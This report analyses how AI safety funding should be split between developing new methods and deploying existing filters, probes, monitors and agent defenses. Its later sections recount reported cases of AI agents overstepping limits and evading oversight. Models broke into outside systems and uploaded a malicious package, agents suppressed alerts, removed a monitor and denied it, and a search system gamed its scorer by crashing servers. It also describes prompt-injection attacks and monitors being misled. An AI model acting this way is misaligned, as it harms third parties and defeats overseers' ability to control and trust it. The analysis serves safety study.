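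Google's researchers also combined the two, but differently from Anthropic's. Their system allows a prompt if the probe's score is very low, flags it if the score is very high, and has Flash judge the uncertain cases in between. One such combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error rate was lowest when the probe passed about 8% of prompts to Flash. The margins of error overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

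The findings helped Google add probes against cyber misuse to the public versions of Gemini. The paper's results come from test sets, so they are not comparable with Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate. The paper has seven authors, and its acknowledgments name fifteen other people for work on adding probes to Gemini. Integration clearly took more than handing over a finished design, though these numbers do not show how many hours anyone worked.

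The team automated some of the research with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that perform best. Starting from an attention probe, AlphaEvolve generated and tested about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap between that probe's error and the best possible result. It developed its own version of using the highest score, and its best design performed about as well as the one the researchers chose.

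The search still needed a lot of work from researchers, who had to build the scoring system, run small trials and fix faults before each larger run. In a related project, AlphaEvolve earned high scores by crashing the test servers, because the scoring rule counted a missing response as a success. The search also depended on cheap training. At 22 times the cost per design, testing 2,500 designs would have cost as much as testing 55,000 on short prompts.

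### What a whole lab spends

Each of these papers covers one filter, but a lab runs many. The closest figure to a lab-wide total comes from OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which reports that "safety reasoning" used as much as 16% of total compute in some launches before October 2025. In safety reasoning, a model reasons about how a written policy applies to each case. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out the content that needs this treatment.

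OpenAI accepts the expense partly because staff can change the written policy faster than they could retrain a classifier. The company often launches a model with strict rules and a lot of compute for checking, then adjusts the rules as it learns the real risks. The 16% is therefore a high point for particular launches, and the usual share may be much lower.

Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons alone come close to 5% of the total cost of running some models, well above the 1% in the company's research from the same month. He does not explain the gap, but some models may still have been using older classifiers, and a filter that adds 1% to the cost of running an expensive model would add 5% for a model that costs a fifth as much to run. Both companies' figures leave out staff, upkeep and losses to users whose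 requests are wrongly refused, so the full cost would be higher.

### When research pays for itself

Anthropic's results show that research can make deployment much cheaper, but the savings depend on traffic. The 2026 paper has 29 authors and credits 15 of them with infrastructure or monitoring work. Suppose such a project took 30 people one year at $500,000 each, or $15 million in total, and cut the cost of running a model by 20%. A lab that spends $75 million a year running models would recover the money in one year, while a firm that spends $1 million a year would need 75 years.

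The smaller firm could copy the published design instead of developing its own. But a firm that pays for access to a closed model cannot install a probe in it, so it must wait for the lab to add one and pass on the saving.

A lab can also use up the savings by protecting against more kinds of harm. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, was good enough at hacking to need strict filters on cybersecurity as well as other topics. When a filter is triggered, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic set the filters cautiously so that it could release the model quickly, and reported that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that a journalist lost access to the stronger model by asking "What is protein?", although the same question worked soon afterwards.

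The 5% counts sessions and the earlier 0.05% counts single requests, so the two are not directly comparable. At 0.05% per request, about 1% of sessions with 20 requests would set off the filter at least once. Fable's filters may therefore have interrupted users up to five times as often as that, though some of those interruptions were justified. As of September 2026, Anthropic also charged customers for some requests that its filters blocked before the model had answered, in the categories where filtering mistakes were rarest.

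### What researchers learned from deployment

Practical use also influenced the research. Anthropic's prototype was secure but was too expensive and refused too often, so the next two rounds of research concentrated on reducing compute and refusals. Google's researchers redesigned their probes because Gemini's users can submit prompts far longer than those in the training data.

Realistic tests can reveal a good deal about a filter before any user depends on it. In both cases, the researchers discovered the problem without needing a full deployment. Anthropic found weaknesses in its older design by paying people to attack it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already noticed in 2025, on test data, that averaging probes do worse on long prompts.

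Testing on real traffic is the best way to measure how often a filter bothers ordinary users, because test sets contain too few of the odd but harmless things people ask. A shadow deployment measures this without refusing anyone. It takes compute and some engineering time, and only a company with live traffic can run one, so outside researchers depend on a lab or deployer to measure a filter's real refusal rate.

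## The case for spending more on deployment

However cheap researchers have made a safety method, it prevents harm only in the systems that use it. The case for moving money from production to deployment rests on four claims:

1. Useful safety methods already exist.
2. Companies use them too little.
3. More money would get companies to use them more.
4. Little money goes to this now.

The case depends on all four. Installing the methods everywhere achieves little if they work badly, and more funding will not increase adoption if companies avoid them for reasons other than cost.

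### Methods that exist but go unused

After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to a shared list of priorities for AI safety research. They came from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society. Although their task was to recommend research, they concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They also said that better methods would not be enough without stronger incentives for developers to adopt them.

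One of the contributors' clearest examples is AI-generated sexual abuse imagery. Developers can already remove abuse material from training data, detect it in a model's output, and attach information to images about where they came from. The contributors considered this science fairly mature. They thought the remaining work was mainly to agree on standards, get companies to adopt the tools, and keep users from stripping the safeguards out of open models. That last task is still partly a research problem.

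Hindsight may make the incidents look easier to prevent than they were. Before an incident, a company has to choose among dozens of safeguards without knowing which one it will need.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, also found that companies were inconsistently applying the new tools researchers had developed for marking and tracing AI-generated content. At least 12 companies, more than twice as many as a year earlier, had published frameworks describing the tests and protections they intend to use as their models become more capable. Each company still has to pay for those tests and protections.

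Bengio and colleagues also give reasons to doubt how much existing methods can do. They think it is often uncertain how well safeguards prevent harm in practice, partly because models change too fast for realistic tests. Fairly simple editing can remove the marks that identify content as AI-generated. Attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time at prompt injection, which involves feeding a model text designed to get around its safeguards.

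If those ten tries were independent, each one would have failed about 93% of the time, since 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5. A defense that usually stops a casual user can therefore still fail against a persistent one. Existing methods seem good enough to justify wider use against accidents and casual misuse, but less so against determined attackers. This doesn't settle whether they will work on much more capable models.

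### Why agent products leave out some defenses

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compares research on the security of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software) with what companies offer. It reviews 59 papers and the public documentation of 21 agent products, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, as of April 2026, and sorts the defenses that involve users or their intentions into five kinds.

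| Defense | How it works | Papers | Products (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope limits | The user sets which files, networks or services the agent can reach | 4 | 16 |
| Approval | The user accepts or rejects individual actions | 5 | 15 |
| Written policies | The user writes rules for the agent | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labels | The user marks which data sources the agent can trust | 8 | 0 |
| Intent anchoring | A language model checks each action against the user's request | 5 | 0 |

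No product offered trust labels or intent anchoring, although 13 papers had studied them. Wang and colleagues call these two the most heavily studied kinds, but written policies have as many papers as the two combined.

Wang and colleagues think companies don't use intent anchoring and trust labels because experience taught them that direct instructions from people are more reliable. Intent anchoring requires inferring what a user wants from a request as vague as "fix this bug", and an attacker who can fool the agent may also be able to fool the model that checks it. Trust labels require users to think about where their data came from in a way that most find unnatural. If this explanation is right, paying companies to install these defenses would waste money, and researchers should develop something else. An advocate of deployment spending might instead conclude that companies are failing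 to install finished research.

The explanation may not apply to every unused method. A system called RTBAS asks for approval only when an action seems risky. In controlled experiments it stopped all targeted attacks and reduced the agent's usefulness by only 2%, yet no product had adopted it. This looks more like a missed opportunity, although a defense that does well in an experiment may do worse once attackers have studied it. Companies may also use defenses they do not describe publicly, which Wang and colleagues could not count.

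Even where companies have installed a defense, it may protect users less than the table suggests. A single coding task can produce dozens of approval requests, and users who tire of them start clicking "yes" without reading. Users also tend to widen an agent's permissions over time, and only two products let users narrow them again. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database. Wang and colleagues attribute the accident to settings that gave the agent write access to live systems during a development task. Better settings could have prevented the deletion without a new invention, so the example supports spending on integration and upkeep.

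### What holds companies back

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on whether money would help. It reviews 161 studies of people who build AI systems in companies. "Responsible AI" includes fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety, so many of the tools in these studies are not safety methods in the narrower sense, but the problems of getting a company to use them are probably similar.

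Use of the tools is growing. In studies from before 2022, many participants had never used or even heard of them. Since 2023, many have used them in their daily work and adapted them to their own products. Companies have also created specialist jobs and written internal policies.

But more than 120 of the studies report that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. Teams have too few people and often have to fit their tests into schedules that product managers have already set. Some had time for only superficial bias checks. In two studies, companies wanted outside experts to help evaluate their models but had too little money or could not match the experts' schedules. More money for staff and experts would help with problems like these.

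More deployment funding would help less directly where staff lack the necessary knowledge, a problem found in more than 120 studies. In one, many participants ran every fairness test in a toolkit without understanding what the tests measured, then used the results to argue that their model was fair. This would have counted as a success in a survey that measured only whether companies used the toolkit. Training could help, but it takes time as well as money.

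More than 100 studies found that tools and guidelines were too general for the people who had to apply them. Hospitals and banks need different tests, as do chatbots and systems that recommend films. Only 19 of the 161 studies proposed a tool for a particular application, industry or stage of development. Developing such tools counts as production spending, even though its purpose is to increase use. A funder who wants more deployment may therefore have to pay for more practical research.

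Low priority is the hardest problem to solve with money, because a company that prefers to put its engineers on new products can spend any extra budget on new products too. Practitioners told researchers that managers became more willing to invest when the work took less effort, when customers asked for it, when it protected the company's reputation, or when a law required it.

These findings come mostly from interviews, and only two of the studies included controlled experiments. People who work on responsible AI also stand to gain from larger budgets for it. Their testimony is good evidence of what gets in their way, but it cannot show how much harm an extra dollar would prevent.

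### The break-even arithmetic from medicine

Medical researchers have tried to put numbers on a similar choice. Woolf and Johnson (2005), in *The Break-Even Point*, asked how much better a new drug has to be to do as much good as getting the old drug to everyone who needs it. They assume that

benefit = efficacy × reach,

where efficacy is the share of deaths that the drug prevents among people who take it, and reach is the share of eligible people who get it. If the old drug has efficacy *e* and reach *c*, delivering it to everyone would prevent a share *e* of all deaths. A new drug with the same reach *c* can match this only if its efficacy is

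*e′* = *e* / *c*.

Woolf and Johnson imagine a disease that kills 100,000 people a year and a drug that prevents 20% of the deaths among patients who get it. If 80% of patients get the drug, it saves 16,000 lives a year. Delivering it to everyone would save 20,000. A better drug that still reached only 80% of patients would have to prevent 25% of deaths among those who got it to save as many. If it reached 60% of patients, it would have to prevent 33.3%, and if it reached half, it would have to be twice as effective as the old drug.

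They then applied the formula to real drugs. Aspirin reduced repeat strokes by 23%, but only 58% of eligible patients received aspirin or a similar drug. For a new drug reaching the same share of patients to prevent as many strokes as giving aspirin to everyone eligible, it would have had to reduce repeat strokes by about 40%, making it over 70% more effective than aspirin. Two newer drugs, tested on almost 23,000 patients, were only 10–12% more effective than aspirin.

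Only a third of eligible heart patients received statins, which lower cholesterol. A new statin would have had to be three times as effective to do as much good as giving the existing ones to every eligible patient. In one trial, researchers put a red reminder notice on the front of patients' charts. Doctors started or increased treatment for 94% of these patients, compared with 10% of the others. Woolf and Johnson calculated that making such reminders routine would save about seven times as many lives as switching to a stronger statin. Their estimate assumes that other clinics would do as well as the one in the trial and that patients would keep taking the pills.

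The case for spending on deployment is strongest when an AI safety method already works well but few systems use it. Suppose a filter stops 80% of the harmful requests it screens but covers only half of all traffic. It stops 40% of harmful requests overall, and would stop 80% at full coverage. Even a perfect replacement would stop only 50% if it also covered half the traffic. Whenever a method's coverage is lower than its efficacy, no new method can match what the old one would achieve at full coverage unless the new one also covers more traffic.

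Few budget decisions are large enough to achieve full delivery, so it is more useful to compare what the next dollar would achieve in deployment and in research. The benefit is reach multiplied by efficacy, so raising either by 10% raises the benefit by 10%. If $1 million could raise the filter's reach from 50% to 55% or its efficacy from 80% to 84%, deployment would increase the benefit by 10% and research by 5%. If the same money could raise efficacy to 90%, research would be the better choice.

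In *Current priorities in health research funding and lack of impact*, Leroy, Habicht and colleagues (2007) compared developing technologies to prevent child deaths with deploying existing ones. They found that 97% of research grants from the US National Institutes of Health and the Gates Foundation went to developing new or improved technologies, which could reduce child mortality by 22% (*Setting Priorities in Child Health Research Investments for South Africa* names the funders). Full use of existing technologies could reduce it by about three times as much, or 63% according to *Closing the know-do gap for child health*.

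The 97% is a share of research grants, and the other 3% went to research on delivering and using treatments. Neither figure includes the much larger sums that health systems spend on treating children. The comparison also leaves out the cost of getting existing treatments to every child, which might far exceed the cost of the research.

Delivery alone also has limits. *Developing new health technologies for neglected diseases* reports that without breakthroughs such as better vaccines, the world is very unlikely to meet its 2030 health targets, which include ending the epidemics of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. It also cites an estimate that the spread of health technologies accounted for about 80% of the fall in child mortality between 1970 and 2000. Both sides can use that estimate, since the technologies had to be invented before they could spread.

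### Where AI differs from medicine

Attackers, unlike diseases, choose their targets. Suppose ten equally capable models are available to the public and nine have good filters. The filters have a reach of 90%, but anyone who wants help with a weapon can use the tenth model. Extending the filters from five models to nine would protect many ordinary users from accidents but would hardly hinder a determined attacker. Most of the benefit against attackers comes from filtering the last model, which is difficult when anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards.

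Woolf and Johnson's formula also assumes that people who miss out on a treatment face the same risk as those who get it. The largest AI labs already run filters on some of their most capable models. Unprotected systems may be less dangerous on average, in which case protecting them would prevent less harm than the formula predicts.

Efficacy is harder to measure in AI than in medicine, and it changes faster. A drug trial can give an efficacy figure that holds for years, while a filter's success rate depends on how many times an attacker tries, and it falls as attackers learn.

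A better method can also increase reach, which the formula treats as fixed. The probes that Anthropic and Google developed cost so little to run that a company can use them on all its traffic. Woolf and Johnson accept that this also happens in medicine, for example when companies develop drugs that patients find more acceptable.

However, the arithmetic suits AI better than health care in one respect. Woolf and Johnson think the most important objection to their argument is that nobody in American health care controls both budgets. Drug companies decide how much to spend on new drugs, while health systems and government agencies decide how much to spend on better delivery. A frontier lab controls both budgets for its own products, so it could act on the calculation.

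### Finding software flaws and fixing them

In software security, AI has recently helped find flaws faster than they are fixed. Anthropic keeps a public list of software flaws that AI has found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes a critical review of the list by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% were therefore marked as fixed. The true share may be higher, since some reports may have been too recent for anyone to act on and the list may not yet show some repairs.

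Finding a software flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. If maintainers can repair 100 flaws a month and AI finds 1,000, finding 2,000 helps only by giving maintainers a better chance of picking out the worst. Until they catch up, money for repairs will do more good than money for searching. The repair money could still fund research, because a tool that writes and tests repairs automatically might clear the backlog faster than hiring more maintainers.

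### Safety beyond the factory gate

Another argument for spending on deployment is that a lab cannot make a model fully safe before release, because safety depends on how each customer uses it. A bank might use a model to assess loans while a hospital uses the same model to decide which patients to see first. The lab does not know the bank's borrowers or the hospital's patients, and it does not decide which records and software the model can access. An attacker can trick an agent into deleting files only if someone has given the agent permission to delete them. Conditions also change after release, as staff come to trust the system and check it less. On this view, every organization that relies on AI needs people who understand the risks of its own system and have the authority to switch it off.

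Other industries divide the work this way. Airlines employ their own safety staff even though Boeing and Airbus build the planes. In 2011, US bank regulators told banks to check the mathematical models they use, including those they buy from other companies.

Research on teams of agents suggests that safety depends on the setup as well as the model. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) investigated why a team of agents can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, which also affects groups of people. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Naming a safety lead and having a coordinator publish a safety specification both helped, but group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

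A lab that tested its model only as a single agent could have missed this problem. A company that deploys a team of agents can apply the remedy itself, probably at little cost. But discovering which remedies worked took research, and a lab could save its customers the trouble by building them into its products.

The best objection to the factory-gate argument concerns catastrophic harms. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, safety staff at a bank or hospital cannot stop another customer from misusing it, and nobody can undo the damage. The lab has to prevent such misuse through its own training, tests and filters. It can also protect all its customers with a single change, whereas if 10,000 companies each hired a safety specialist for $200,000 a year, they would spend $2 billion a year and duplicate much of each other's work.

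The lab's filters are also a form of deployment, so this objection does not count against deployment spending in general. It means the lab should pay for protection against the rare harms that no customer can contain, while customers deal with the problems that depend on their own data, permissions and staff. The factory-gate argument is therefore more useful for deciding where to spend deployment money than for deciding how much to take from research.

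### How much money already goes to deployment

The claim that deployment receives little money has the weakest support. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, gives one estimate, that funding for "safety implementation" is less than 10% of funding for all research. It based this figure on quick estimates and included it in its summary of a review of AI safety work that Michael Dickens wrote for the organization. Dickens writes that he did not seriously try to compare the amount of research with the amount of policy work and advocacy, though he believes research gets much more money.

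"Implementation" in this estimate mainly means policy advocacy and communication, such as drafting laws and briefing officials. This work can persuade or force companies to pay the safety tax, but the estimate does not cover the engineers who install filters or the computers that run them. Dickens also cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that AI governance has three times as many researchers as advocates. This gap is much smaller than ten to one, but the LinkedIn estimate counts people instead of money and leaves out technical research.

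The claim may be wrong for the largest labs, given the running costs that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported. A lab that spent $10 billion a year running its models and 5% of that on filters, roughly Anthropic's share for some models, would spend $500 million on filters. That would pay for 1,000 researchers at $500,000 each. Such a lab might do better to spend some of the money on making its filters cheaper.

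A company can spend heavily on computing and still have too few people to retrain filters, review doubtful cases and check permissions. Smaller companies have less computing power and fewer staff. Deng and colleagues found that startups struggled more than large technology companies to support responsible-AI work, because they had to move fast to survive and often had no dedicated team. The case for more deployment money is therefore strongest for upkeep and for companies that build on other firms' models, and weakest for the computing budgets of the largest labs.

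## The case for spending more on new methods

A safety method that works on today's models may fail on stronger ones, however widely companies use it. The case for moving money from deployment to production rests on four premises:

1. Present methods will not be enough for much more capable systems.
2. An inadequate method leaves most of the risk in place even when everyone uses it, and may make people overconfident.
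3. Some research consists of steps that have to follow one another over years, so nobody can buy the result at the last moment.
4. Everyone can use one discovery, while one installation protects one system.

The first premise matters most. If it is false, deploying existing methods would deal with most of the danger, though research can still make protection cheaper, as it did for filters.

### What would have prevented the incidents of 2026

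In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test required the model to retrieve a piece of secret information from a fictional target. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

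Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the tests had run without internet access, as intended. Its filters against hacking would also have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, but they would have blocked the tests too, since the tests require a model to hack. Isolating the tests from the internet was therefore the practical remedy, and it needed no new research.

Isolation would have prevented the damage but not changed the behavior that caused it. Mythos 5 explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers replayed parts of the test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model continued much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed anything this severe, and its investigation found no single root cause.

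Anthropic had only early versions of training tasks that reward a model for accepting failure when a task is impossible. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. The company chose the version without them because staff found it much more usable and it did only slightly worse on alignment tests. It now considers this choice a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers went back to a partly trained copy of the model and continued its training with a wider set of such tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5.

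When Anthropic made this choice, it had little evidence that the tasks would help and some weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Earlier, fairly practical research could have led to a better decision, so what looks like a failure to deploy an existing method may partly reflect a lack of research.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July after escaping from their test environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company had not applied its product safeguards to these internal tests. In later experiments, adding the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT could make the model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI also had monitors that check a model's written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. The company calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security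 team more than a day before the break-in. The monitors available in July might have done worse, because OpenAI has since improved them with hindsight.

Other parts of the failure were harder to prevent. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment, but the agents escaped through previously unknown software flaws. Cheating and unauthorized communication between agents had also become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. OpenAI is now training its models against these behaviors, but it warns that future incidents may look different, and it is still trying to develop general techniques against unforeseen misbehavior.

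Two smaller incidents followed in October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, one agent suppressed security alerts because it took an instruction not to send Slack messages to cover them. Another removed a safety monitor while copying code, then wrongly denied it. Ordinary access controls can keep an agent from editing its own monitor, and OpenAI is making its monitoring harder to disable. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* adds that agents had several times launched software with monitoring switched off, a gap that engineers can close. But engineers cannot tell from access controls whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tend to evade oversight, and OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet.

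In all these cases, known practices would have prevented or limited much of the harm, so spending more on deployment would have been the quicker way to avoid it. But the developers did not fully understand why the models behaved as they did, and more deployment spending would not have changed that. Understanding the causes will matter more if future models are better at getting around controls.

Anthropic's decision in November to hold back new models is a different kind of evidence, because it concerns safeguards the company had already installed. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the general release of some frontier models will wait until the company's systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. Amodei described the resulting delays as costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced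 AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic therefore judged its existing protection inadequate despite having a strong commercial reason to release its models. The decision does not show whether the company needs new methods or just more engineering. It is moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, and they could do either.

### How far the evidence reaches

These incidents involve current models, while the first premise is a forecast about much stronger ones. One reason to believe the forecast is that testing is becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that models more often recognize when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Anthropic expects audits to become harder, partly because models may eventually act in ways too sophisticated for a test to simulate. Developers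 could then be unable to establish whether a safeguard works.

Anthropic also has evidence that supports spending more on new methods. In a simulated hacking test with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly concluding that the environment was a simulation, so it is unclear how they would behave in a real one. Anthropic thinks current training approaches can probably fix these particular failures, but it says that reliably aligning extremely powerful models is an unsolved technical challenge.

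Amodei holds that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) describes this as a belief that careful operation and moderate caution are enough. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he says Amodei's essay doesn't explain why more powerful AI would be safe too. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people).

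Nobody can test a safeguard on a system that does not exist yet, so disagreement about whether present methods will work on stronger systems will probably last. A funder who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that they will fail still has good reason to fund some research into alternatives.

### Thirty percent everywhere or ninety percent at half

Suppose a harm is spread evenly across developers. A weak method that every developer uses stops 30% of it. A better method stops 90% of the harm at each developer that uses it, but only half of them do, so it stops 45% overall (0.9 × 0.5). The better method prevents more harm even though it leaves half the developers with no protection.

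The ranking reverses if the better method has yet to be developed and researchers have only a one-in-two chance of finding it. The expected benefit is then 22.5%, less than the 30% from installing the weak method everywhere. Research would need a two-in-three chance of success to match that 30%.

This calculation assumes that failed research leaves everyone unprotected. If half the developers already use the weak method, they can keep it, and it stops 15% of the harm. The expected benefit of research is then

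0.5 × 45% + 0.5 × 15% = 30%,

exactly as much as installing the weak method everywhere. More generally, research breaks even when its chance of success is

*p* = (*D* − *B*) / (*N* − *B*),

where *D* is the share of harm that full deployment of the old method would stop, *N* is the share the new method would stop if researchers found it, and *B* is the share that existing protection stops anyway. If developers already had enough protection to stop 25% of the harm, research would need only a one-in-four chance. Research is therefore a better bet once the existing method is already in wide use.

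A better method is worth less the later it is discovered. If the harm continues at a steady rate for ten years and the better method arrives after four, it stops 45% of the harm in the remaining six years, or 27% of the total. That is slightly less than the weak method would stop if used throughout. But if early systems are so limited that only a tenth of the harm occurs in the first four years, the late method stops 40.5% of the total. People who expect most of the danger to come from future systems therefore have more reason to favor research, as long as it succeeds in time.

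When a risk recurs each year, weak methods also reduce the long-run risk by less than their annual effect suggests. A developer with a 10% chance of a serious accident each year, independent of other years, would have a 65% chance of at least one in ten years. A method that cuts the annual risk by 30% would lower this only to 52%, while one that cuts it by 90% would lower it to 10%.

### False confidence

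A weak safeguard can do harm if people trust it too much. If a method cuts the risk of each dangerous use of a system by 30%, but people respond by using the system in dangerous ways 50% more often, the total risk rises by 5% (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). An increase in use of about 43% would be enough to cancel the benefit.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, has a similar fear about whole companies. He considers a proposal to make developers halt development unless they can convince outside auditors that a model is safe. Westover argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would have to rely on loose judgment while under heavy pressure to let development continue. He expects companies would keep taking the same risks with the auditors' approval.

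Anthropic checked whether one of its monitors, a language model that reviews records of other models' activity, would have caught Mythos 5 in the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it was misled by Mythos 5's repeated written claims that it was in a simulation. With this reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Staff who relied on the first result would have seen little cause for concern. In its first report in July, Anthropic also relied too heavily on what the models had written, and described the incidents as closer to operational failures.

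This is a reason to test safeguards harder before trusting them, but not always a reason to invent new ones. People can just as easily put too much trust in a new method because it did well in a few experiments. Developers can also protect themselves by using several methods that fail in different ways. Anthropic's newer monitors, which stop a model while it is acting, reliably caught the behavior that the older one missed. Installing safeguards does not oblige a company to treat them as adequate, as Anthropic showed when it held back its models.

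### Research that money cannot hurry

Some steps in research cannot begin until others are complete. If a project includes *s* years of steps that have to follow one another and *w* researcher-years of work that people can share, then *n* researchers need about

time = *s* + *w*/*n*.

Suppose *s* is 3 years and *w* is 60 researcher-years. Twenty researchers would finish in 6 years, 60 in 4 years, and 600 in 3.1 years, so a funder who started 2 years before a dangerous system arrived would be too late with any budget.

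Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is a plausible example. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that Anthropic had supported an interpretability team since its early days, although the work had no commercial value for about the first four years. The next month, he wrote that interpretability still lagged behind AI as a whole, which was advancing very quickly. When Anthropic used interpretability in 2026 to check whether Mythos 5's statements matched its internal state, it got only weak evidence. A company that had started this research only then would have had even less to work with.

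People who think safety research needs time disagree about how much. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's view that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to advance alignment. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower AI development, and probably an international agreement. He and Westover write mainly about how to slow AI development, and neither argues for taking money from deployment. Their views support early research only if other means do not slow development enough.

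The time available to develop new methods may also be shrinking. WPXI reports that METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, capabilities would advance as much during a four-year research project as they would have in eight years at the earlier rate. AI might also speed up the research, so the project might take less than four years.

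Nobody has measured *s* for safety research in general, and it is probably small for much of the work. For example, Anthropic could expand its training tasks and test them again without waiting for a theory of why models reason in biased ways. The argument from serial time is strongest for research into basic questions, such as how to tell what a model is really trying to do, and gives little reason to hurry small improvements such as a slightly better filter.

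### One discovery, many systems

In the same 2025 talk, Amodei described interpretability as a public good that benefits everyone. One developer's use of a published discovery leaves just as much of it for others, whereas a reviewer hired by one company cannot also work full-time for the next. If researchers spend *F* on a discovery and each of *n* developers spends *i* to install it, then

cost per developer = *F*/*n* + *i*.

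If a method costs $10 million to research and $300,000 to install at each developer, the cost per developer is $2.3 million if five use it and $310,000 if a thousand do. The advantage of sharing is therefore smaller for a method that only a few frontier labs need, unless they can reuse it on many later models. With a thousand users, nearly all the money goes to installation, so extending the protection to more developers may still be expensive even though sharing the discovery is cheap.

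A free method can go unused even inside the organization that invented it. OpenAI had already developed its reasoning monitors and ran them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but it left them off the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. A funder who pays for a discovery and assumes everyone will use it may considerably overestimate its value.

### Research on the wrong problem

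Researchers who work far from real systems may prepare for failures that never happen and overlook those that do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. When a limited number of staff used it, they saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests and monitoring based on what it had learned, and restored limited access.

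Anthropic's testing had a similar gap. Before the incidents, it had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted targets. Amodei calls current models an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong. On this view, some deployment spending also supports research, because researchers learn from deployment which problems to study.

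But as with the filters, neither company needed a full deployment to learn these lessons. OpenAI learned from limited internal use, and Anthropic learned from tests before release, though real companies suffered the consequences. Outside researchers have more trouble getting access to capable models and realistic tasks, so a funder might do more good by paying for that access than by funding more of the same research without it.

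Learning only from past incidents is also dangerous. A lab that trains its models to pass a test that recreates the last failure may still be unprepared for the next one. This is one argument for funding some basic research that has no obvious use yet.

### When safety research speeds up AI

Safety research can also make AI more powerful or bring it into use sooner. A model that reliably does what people want is a better product, and a method for understanding models may help engineers improve them. By 2025, Amodei saw some commercial value in interpretability, though he still thought it was a long way off.

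Safer methods can also lead a cautious developer to release a system that it would otherwise have held back. Suppose it releases a system only if it puts the chance of a disaster below 2%. It would hold back a system with a 3% chance, but if research lowers the chance to 1.5%, it releases the system and exposes the public to a 1.5% risk that they would otherwise have avoided. The effect depends on what developers would have done without the research. If a less careful competitor would have released an equally dangerous system anyway and now adopts the safer method, the research halves the public's risk from 3% to 1.5%.

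Anthropic's held-back models are a real case of the first kind, since better protection against misuse will lead directly to their release. Better tests can instead delay a release. If the developer in the example believes the chance of disaster is 1.5% and a new test shows it is 4%, that result keeps the system off the market until someone makes it safer.

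## How safety methods lose their value

A safety method can stop being useful while a company still relies on it. This obsolescence both shortens the useful life of research and adds to the upkeep of every deployment.

General knowledge, methods, and installations can all lose value, and they tend to do so at different speeds. General knowledge is what researchers understand, for example that a model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless requests. A method is a particular way of using that knowledge, such as a design for a probe. An installation is one copy of the method in one system. A lab can replace a failed installation by fitting the same method again, but if the method fails, so does every installation of it.

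### When the model changes

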